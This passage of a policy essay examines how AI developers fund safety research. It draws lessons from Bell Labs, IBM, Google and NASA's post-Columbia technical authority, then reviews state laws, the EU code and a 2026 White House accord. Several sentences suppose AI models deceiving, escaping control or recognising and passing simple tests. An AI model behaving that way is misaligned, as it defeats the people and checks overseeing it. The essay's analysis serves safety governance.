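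In terms of the funding rule, the hurdle *h* stayed low, and a standing formula replaced much of the yearly judgement about *v*. The formula was more reliable than OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute because the fee was a share of each year's revenue and grew with the business. The telephone companies also paid the fee under contracts that regulators could examine.

In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle an antitrust case, and the fees stopped. The local companies set up a joint laboratory, Bellcore. AT&T kept Bell Labs but now had to support it from businesses with competitors, such as long-distance calls and equipment. Most of Bell Labs went to Lucent, an equipment maker that AT&T spun off in 1996, and Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. In 2008 the merged company withdrew from basic physics research, the field that had made Bell Labs famous.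 Nokia still runs a laboratory under the name. The laboratory therefore lasted longer than some of its most important research, though other causes may have contributed in the 24 years between the break-up and the end of the physics research, including the collapse in telecommunications spending after 2000.

No AI developer has customers who must pay for its research. Alphabet's profits from search are probably the closest equivalent, but no regulator approves a research fee, and Alphabet can spend the money on something else. Research at Bell Labs also rarely threatened the telephone business, and work such as improving the transistor made AT&T's equipment better. Safety research is different because a finding may delay a launch. Bell Labs is therefore good evidence that steady income can support long-term research, but much weaker evidence about whether a company will keep paying for research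 that produces unwelcome results.

### Research joined to products at IBM and Google

In the 1980s, IBM tried another way of paying for research. Its central research division set up joint programmes with the product divisions, and both sides contributed money and staff and agreed on what the work should deliver. Each joint project had a user from the start, but it needed a product division willing to pay part of the cost.

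Closer ties with products did not reduce IBM's published science at first. Its scientists published 594 papers in 1981 and 1,212 in 1992, according to Arora and colleagues. By 2006 the number had fallen to 602, while IBM's patents had risen from 853 in 1992 to 3,626. The joint programmes were not the only likely cause, since IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993 and had also changed how it rewarded its scientists. From 1989 they had to earn between a quarter and a half of their "points" through patents, according to a study by Bhaskarbhatla and Hegde that Arora and colleagues cite. A company can therefore redirect a research group by changing how it rewards researchers, without closing the group or moving anyone.

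Google went further than IBM and often gave research and engineering to the same people. *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012) explains that a single team would typically explore an idea, write the software and help run the service. Google hoped to avoid handing inventions from a laboratory to a product group, which other companies had struggled to do. Xerox's laboratory, for instance, invented the graphical interface, but Apple and Microsoft profited most from it. Google's researchers could also test ideas on real users and on a scale few separate laboratories could match.

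Google used several versions of this model. Product teams solved some research problems themselves, for example by building new systems for storing and processing data. The research group built and ran Google Translate, passed audio and video matching techniques to YouTube, and worked jointly with the advertising teams. Work on YouTube's recommendations went the other way, starting in engineering groups and later moving to a research team, which tried a different and perhaps deeper method. Even a company committed to integration sometimes needed a team that could give a project more time.

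Google wanted research to help users "within a few years at most", so it divided longer projects into measurable steps, each of which might have some commercial value. Spector and colleagues compare this to hill climbing, where each small step leads upwards. They admit that the method might fail if progress required large leaps in very different directions, and that it probably favours incremental research. They also admit that people so close to daily product work can easily miss new developments. Google tried to compensate by bringing in visiting academics and supporting a few bolder projects, such as self-driving cars. Safety research suits this approach when a team can measure its progress after every change, which is rarely possible for dangers in AI models that do not exist yet.

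Product-linked research can still produce large advances. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it first on translation. Google's researchers also published more as the company grew, from 13 papers in 2003 to 279 in 2011. But Spector and his co-authors were describing an organisation they helped to run, and they did not compare it with research at other companies. Their examples show what integrated research can achieve but leave out projects that Google never started.

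### Why a head office may fund broader research

Suppose a new technique costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five product divisions $4 million. It would save the company $20 million in total, but no single division would pay $10 million to save $4 million. The divisions could share the cost if they agreed on who pays and which version to build. A head office with its own research budget can fund the work without that negotiation. Much safety research is similar, since a better way to detect deception in a model would help every product that uses the model.

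Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, compared the patents of about 70 large companies, some of which ran research centrally while others left it to their divisions. They measured a patent's influence by the later patents that cited it and the range of technologies those patents covered, and they also measured how widely each invention drew on earlier technology. Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) note in their summary of the evidence that centralised research was associated with inventions that had broader influence and drew on a wider range of earlier technology. They also cite a later study in which centralised companies obtained more patents per dollar of research.

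These studies don't establish whether central laboratories cause broader patents, because a company with many technologies may both prefer a central laboratory and produce broader patents. Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) point out that the earlier work compared companies with different structures but didn't follow what happened when a company changed its own. The results are a reason to fund some safety research centrally, but patents don't measure whether research made a product safer, and the studies did not examine how long central laboratories survived.

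### Why large companies did less science

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi followed over time 4,608 publicly traded American companies that spent money on research and development and held at least one patent between 1980 and 2006. They identified 452,297 scientific papers with at least one author at these companies. Companies already publishing in the early 1980s averaged about 19 papers a year then and about 14 a year a decade later. The number of papers in the top quarter of journals fell by about a third, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. Patenting grew over the same period.

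They also estimated what investors thought the science was worth, by relating each company's market value to its stock of past papers. Recent and frequently cited papers counted for more. Among companies with established research, a stock 1% larger went with a market value about 0.06% higher in the 1980s. The average company in this group was worth $4,224 million and had a stock of 286 papers, so the value that went with one more paper was

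0.06 × $4,224 million ÷ 286 ≈ $0.9 million

By the end of the second decade, the 0.06 figure had fallen to 0.02, which makes a paper worth about $0.3 million, but the value of patents had not fallen.

Companies' existing stock of knowledge lost value, which suggests that they were gaining less from doing science themselves. If research had only become more expensive, that stock should have gained value, because replacing it would cost more. Greater secrecy is also a poor explanation. A company that wanted a smaller firm's scientists would pay for them even if it planned to stop them publishing, yet in a sample of 26,884 acquisitions, the link between a firm's papers and the price paid for it almost disappeared in the later years.

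Science remained useful for invention. Among companies that published, patents cited scientific papers more often than before, and the cited papers were no older. Arora and colleagues think one likely reason for the decline is that companies could increasingly get scientific results from universities and start-ups. Other likely reasons include pressure from investors for quick returns and a narrower range of businesses in each company, which makes an unexpected discovery less likely to be useful. An earlier draft also linked the decline to globalisation. The published study discusses these causes but does not test them.

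It is also uncertain whether competition reduces research. Arora and his co-authors cite one study in which European companies that faced more Chinese imports spent more on research and patented more, and another in which American companies that faced more of these imports patented less. Competition leaves companies less money for research, but developing a new product may be their best way to escape it.

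Outsiders can probably replace less of an AI developer's safety research than of these companies' research. A drug company can buy a promising molecule from a start-up, but outsiders can seldom study an unreleased frontier model without its developer's help. Even in ordinary science, universities and small firms did not fully replace corporate laboratories, as Arora and colleagues argue in a later paper, partly because the laboratories combined many disciplines on a large scale. A developer that needs safety research therefore has more reason to keep doing it itself.

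### NASA's safety staff and the programme they checked

NASA's safety work had an immediate use, and NASA always kept some version of it. The safety staff's problem, unlike that of the scientists at Bell Labs, was that the programmes they checked controlled much of their funding.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. The shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. During the flight, a team of engineers had asked for images of the damage, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without that evidence. Safety staff attended the main meetings but were largely silent, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

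The board attributed that silence partly to funding. Each programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from the safety office at a NASA field centre, so it funded the experts who were supposed to oversee it. Those experts also lacked the resources to do their own detailed analysis. In a dispute, they could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information.

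Reporting lines further weakened the independence of NASA's safety staff. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at different points in the safety process, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. OpenAI has a similar conflict because one executive is responsible for both research and safety. At the Kennedy Space Center, NASA had integrated safety staff into the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight, and the board thought this made them even more dependent on the programme.

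NASA had received warnings about such dependence for decades. After Challenger exploded in 1986, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* described a "silent safety program". Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to a crucial teleconference the day before the launch. The commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority, and safety work still depended on programmes and field centres for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited government agencies for Congress, recommended central funding, but NASA had not introduced it by the time Columbia was lost.

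| Period | What prompted the change | What NASA set up | Who paid or directed the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1967 | Apollo 1 fire | Safety offices at headquarters and field centres | The programmes they checked supplied the money |
| From 1986 | Loss of Challenger | A new headquarters safety office | Programmes and field centres still paid for safety work |
| 2004 to about 2006 | Loss of Columbia | Individual engineers with authority over technical requirements | NASA's chief engineer, with money from a headquarters pool |
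| From 2006 | A new NASA administrator | Authority within existing engineering departments | Field centre directors, who answered to headquarters |

The board proposed an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set technical standards, decide which events counted as abnormal, verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body that could waive a requirement. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 components or hazards in the most critical class, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. It had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. Board member Stephen Turcotte said that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins", as Warwick reported in Flight International.

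The board criticised NASA for separating system safety engineering from mainstream engineering, which left safety engineers too weak to influence design. It preferred the model of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, where the engineers in charge of technical requirements are also responsible for safety but do not answer to the managers of cost and schedule. By 2003 that programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

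The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks US Air Force launches. Those launches had failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The board credited the checks with much of the difference, but the two groups of launches may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and experience.

### What NASA built and how it changed

NASA first announced an independent Engineering and Safety Center, whose experts could investigate problems in any programme (SpaceRef's *NASA Announces Independent Engineering and Safety Center*). Its founding plan gave the headquarters safety chief authority over its funding. For the technical authority, NASA recruited Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral who had briefed the board on the Navy's submarine safety programme. SpaceNews reported that Administrator Sean O'Keefe called the technical authority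 one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations.

Cantrell's system gave authority to named engineers, called warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and others for an engineering discipline across NASA. They could not report to a programme manager, and headquarters paid for their work. On questions of human safety they had the same standing as the programme manager, and either side could take a dispute to headquarters. Putting this arrangement into practice was the biggest challenge for NASA's chief engineer, Rex Geveden, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). Geveden said people felt the arrangement was putting engineering "back on equal footing with project management".

 

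Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, kept a separate technical authority but moved it into NASA's existing engineering departments. In emails to managers in early 2006, he divided responsibility for a launch into three parts. The technical authority certified that the requirements, if met, would make the flight safe. The programme manager certified that the programme had met them. The safety office certified that the manager had complied. Programme managers could still decide how to balance cost, schedule and performance, but they could not change the safety requirements. The three lines of authority met only at the top of NASA.

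Griffin's version was closer to a mixed arrangement than the board's recommendation was. Some engineers with technical authority now also did engineering work for the programmes. This gave them the knowledge that the safety staff who had stayed silent lacked, but it risked making them too familiar with the people they checked. They had some protection because they reported through the field centre directors to the administrator, bypassing the programme manager.

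This arrangement has lasted much longer than the warrants. NASA later recognised three technical authorities, for engineering, safety, and health and medicine, and states in its *Technical Authority FAQs* that they implement the board's recommendation. In 2018 the agency reviewed the system and considered options for changing it. Its leaders directed that the structure and scope stay the same, according to NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018). The shuttle programme, which had prompted the authority's creation, had ended seven years earlier.

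It is harder to tell whether the authority made flights safer. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence of improvement. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68%, or (111/113)²².

NASA also differs from an AI developer in ways that made independent checking easier. The shuttle flew a few times a year, and engineers could write many of its requirements as measurable limits on physical parts. AI developers may release several models in a few months, and nobody can yet write a comparable list of requirements for a safe model. If the rules are vague, an office with authority over waivers has little to enforce. NASA had no commercial rival to beat to a launch, although it faced budget cuts and pressure to finish the International Space Station. After each accident,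 outside investigators could question its staff and publish what they found.

### Patience and independence

Long-range research needs a funder who will wait for results. Suppose a project takes ten years and each annual budget review has a 10% chance of ending it. Its chance of surviving all nine reviews is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If the company instead commits money for five years at a time, the project faces only one review, and with the same 10% risk its chance of surviving is 90%. Bell Labs' fees worked somewhat like the longer commitment. They continued while the results were uncertain, which mattered more than who paid them.

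A launch safety check is independent only if the person who wants to launch cannot cut the checker's budget, choose a more agreeable checker or keep the findings from whoever makes the decision. Longer-term funding would not have solved this problem for NASA's safety staff. A check takes weeks or months, so a one-year budget can be enough, and a ten-year contract would be little help if the programme manager could cancel it after a critical report.

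The two kinds of work also need different relationships with product teams. Long-range researchers can spend months away from a product, though they still need access to current models. Checkers need to be close enough to understand how engineers built the system, but someone outside the product team has to set their pay and hear their objections. An interpretability researcher who studies basic theory and also examines each new model before release needs both kinds of protection. A five-year research budget would protect the theoretical work, but it wouldn't stop a launch manager from ignoring the examination's findings.

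## Can laws and public commitments keep safety research funded?

Laws and public commitments could also protect safety staff. AI developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, and California, New York and Illinois later passed laws on it. The EU has a code of practice, and six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. A rule can secure a team's funding if it requires something that costs money and someone outside the company can insist on it. Most of these rules require documents, tests or audits, and none sets a minimum budget for research.

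| Rule | Does it require a team? | Does it require a budget? | What else must the company do? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | An advisory group | No | Put safeguards in place before a risky release | OpenAI |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Much the same | State attorney general |
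| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | State attorney general |
| EU code of practice | People with assigned duties | "Appropriate" resources, no amount | Write a safety framework and follow it | European Commission |
| White House accord | Yes | No | Keep working controls and hire an auditor | Nobody |

### Promises that a company can change

A voluntary safety framework can help protect funding for the work it describes. If a company has promised not to release a dangerous model without certain safeguards, cutting the staff who build those safeguards would delay the release. But the company can change the promise because it set the terms itself.

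Vague promises give less protection. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration in July 2023, and eight more did so that September. The commitments, listed in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), include prioritizing research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, but don't set a level of funding. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a FedScoop reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some said they would (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). The others may have continued the work anyway, and it was never clear that the companies had done it because of the pledge.

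If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A reasonable argument for this exception is that a filter on one chatbot prevents little harm if another chatbot gives the same dangerous advice freely, so the money spent on the filter might do more good elsewhere.

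The least careful developer can then lower everyone else's standards. Suppose a careless release creates a 2% yearly chance of a disaster, and five other developers relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each could call its own addition too small to matter, but together they raise the chance to 3%.

The exception also weakens safety staff's position in budget meetings. For example, a safeguard project might cost 10 and be worth 9 to a company's leaders. If the framework makes a launch depend on the project, its value rises by 6 to 15, and leaders fund it even under strong pressure, when they only fund projects like it if they are worth at least 14. Then a rival releases a similar model without the safeguard, and the company waives its requirement. The project's value falls back to 9 just as the pressure rises, and 9 would not cover its cost even without that pressure.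 Anthropic used a similar argument about less careful rivals when it dropped its commitment to pause.

Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing on a common standard, but an agreement between competitors carries legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A law can hold all the developers it covers to a common standard without that risk.

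### What the three state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security and incident response. The ninth is "internal governance practices" that make sure the company carries out the rest. A developer can meet that requirement with a separate safety team, embedded staff or a committee.

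The law creates steady work for testers, but it does not require research on systems that do not exist yet. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

The developer must also follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This could make a reserved budget enforceable. If OpenAI had put its promise of 20% of its compute into such a framework, with an amount for each year, the state could have sued over a shortfall. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Leaving budget figures out also carries no legal risk, so a company's lawyers have good reason to advise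 against including them.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. The maximum for one violation, $1 million, is about 0.02% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. A company that closed a 20-person team costing $1 million per person each year would save $20 million a year, even if the closure broke its framework and led to that maximum penalty. A public lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the penalty.

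California also protects some employees who report problems. A developer can't use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model that escapes control and kills someone. That clearly includes people who test models before release, but it might not include researchers working on the theory of future systems, though California's general whistleblower law still applies to them.

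Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million each. Large developers must also pay the costs of a new state office that administers the law. This is the only funding the law secures, and none of it goes to safety researchers. The office can consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and could perhaps use that power to request the headcounts and compute figures that companies have mostly refused to publish.

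Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law is the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but may redact matters such as trade secrets and security.

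Illinois auditors must also assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its duties. They could report that a safety chief has a title but no power over launches, which outsiders can rarely find out. NASA's safety staff got their funding from the programmes they checked, and the Illinois rules remove part of that problem. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year. The audit also covers compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so a company can make it easier to pass by promising less.

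### The EU code and the question of resources

The EU's AI Act is binding. Developers can show compliance by following its code of practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the limit would be about $138 million.

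The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest to a budget requirement. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. Their governing bodies must make sure the people with these duties get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Companies should also give staff who assess risks enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking.

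The requirement doesn't put a number on "appropriate", so a regulator would struggle to prove that a team with 3% of the compute should have had 5%. It still helps safety staff, who can ask for chips by pointing to a duty their company has accepted. It helps long-range researchers only if the company has given them one of the assigned duties. That favours mixed arrangements, such as an interpretability group that examines each model before release, because a group that works only on theory probably has no claim on these resources.

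### How OpenAI turns legal duties into work

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the California law and the EU code. Under the framework, OpenAI assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. Before a release, staff test whether the model has reached a higher tier of danger. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards or hold the model back. If the company accepts the risk, staff must write down the reasons and the conditions under which they would no longer hold.

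After releasing its most capable models, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update their safety reports. Response teams investigate incidents, and staff reassess the framework at least once a year. The legal department oversees changes to the framework, and important changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company. Because someone has to do this work, testers, investigators and lawyers have a fairly secure place in the company, but the framework sets no budget, headcount or share of compute for any of these steps.

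The framework also doesn't protect particular jobs. The Head of Preparedness is one of the people who may propose changes, but nothing requires OpenAI to have one. OpenAI denies that it disbanded its Preparedness team that July, but doing so would not have broken the framework as long as someone else did the tests.

The parts on future dangers are the least developed. Most of the tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory", and OpenAI is still working out how to assess harmful manipulation. Better tests would need more research, so the law could give that research a use inside the company, but for now OpenAI can describe its methods as unfinished and continue.

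OpenAI also keeps its older commitments in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. It calls this document the foundation of its approach and says that some of its practices go beyond the law (OpenAI (2026)). But it has named the newer document as the framework that California requires, so the state can penalise OpenAI for failing to follow that one. The state could probably act on the Preparedness Framework, which contains the exception for competition, only if OpenAI misled people about how it manages catastrophic risks.

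### What is an "internal team" under the White House accord?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the only one of these rules that explicitly calls for an internal safety team. Its four layers are controls on the models, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. At a meeting on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

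The accord, as worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, requires only internal auditing from the team. The team must make sure that the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems. The accord does not require the team to do research, and it sets no size, budget or reporting line for the team.

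The accord uses the word "independent" for the outside auditor and the board committee, but not for the internal team, so a team that reports to the head of model training could meet the requirement. The one modest protection is that the board committee must receive reports from both the teams that operate the controls and internal auditors. This suggests that the signers saw these as different people, and it gives the auditors a route to the board that bypasses the executives in charge of releases.

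Crowell & Moring note that many developers already have safety teams, so a company may not have to hire anyone to comply with the safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that the signers did not accept a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no penalty, though a listed company that announced an auditor it had not hired would risk misleading its investors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same principles.

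### Which safety work gains from these rules?

Together, the rules give companies a strong reason to keep people who test models, write reports and handle incidents. In the funding rule's terms, the rules raise *p* for this work, because a company that neglects it risks a penalty or a delayed release. The people doing the work can be integrated or separate, as long as the company produces the results.

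Laws that require testing and reporting could even reduce the staff for long-range research. Suppose a safety department has 20 people, with 8 on testing and reporting and 12 on long-range research. If new laws raise the number needed for testing and reporting to 12, and the company does not expand the department, only 8 remain for long-range research. The company can still truthfully say that it has as many safety staff as before.

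The rules also leave out much of the harm that products cause after release. The three state laws define a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The harm from a chatbot that makes many users a little more dependent on it falls far below that threshold. The EU code's category of harmful manipulation comes closer to covering this harm, but it mainly concerns deliberate attempts to distort people's behaviour on a large scale.

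Testing rules may well lead companies to fund deeper research eventually. Interpretability, for example, was basic research for years before Anthropic used it in release checks. If regulators or auditors start rejecting simple tests because models can recognise them, companies will need more work of this kind. But a company can wait until then to pay for it, and research that takes five years may come too late.

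### Money from outside the company

Governments and foundations can pay for research that companies have little reason to fund. For example, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for research on mathematical proofs of safety through its Safeguarded AI programme. Companies were publishing little such work, so the money probably increased total spending on it. A grant for routine product testing might instead let a company spend less of its own money.

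The British programme's £59 million budget is small compared with the developers' budgets. Anthropic's cloud contracts alone come to at least $120 million a day if the company spreads them evenly over ten years, so the £59 million would cover less than one day. That is enough to employ many researchers in mathematical theory, which needs few chips, but it would not pay for many experiments at the scale of a frontier model.

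Public computing power could support safety research, but California has not yet funded it. SB 53 sets up a 14-person group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and to report by 1 January 2027. Even this planning depends on the legislature providing money. The cluster would serve research that benefits the public, with no share reserved for safety.

Outside funders can lose interest or change priorities, just as company leaders can. Their main advantage is that they can keep funding research on a question after a company drops it. If a developer closes a long-range team, a grant may let its members continue at a university or non-profit. They would still need the developer's permission to study its unreleased models.
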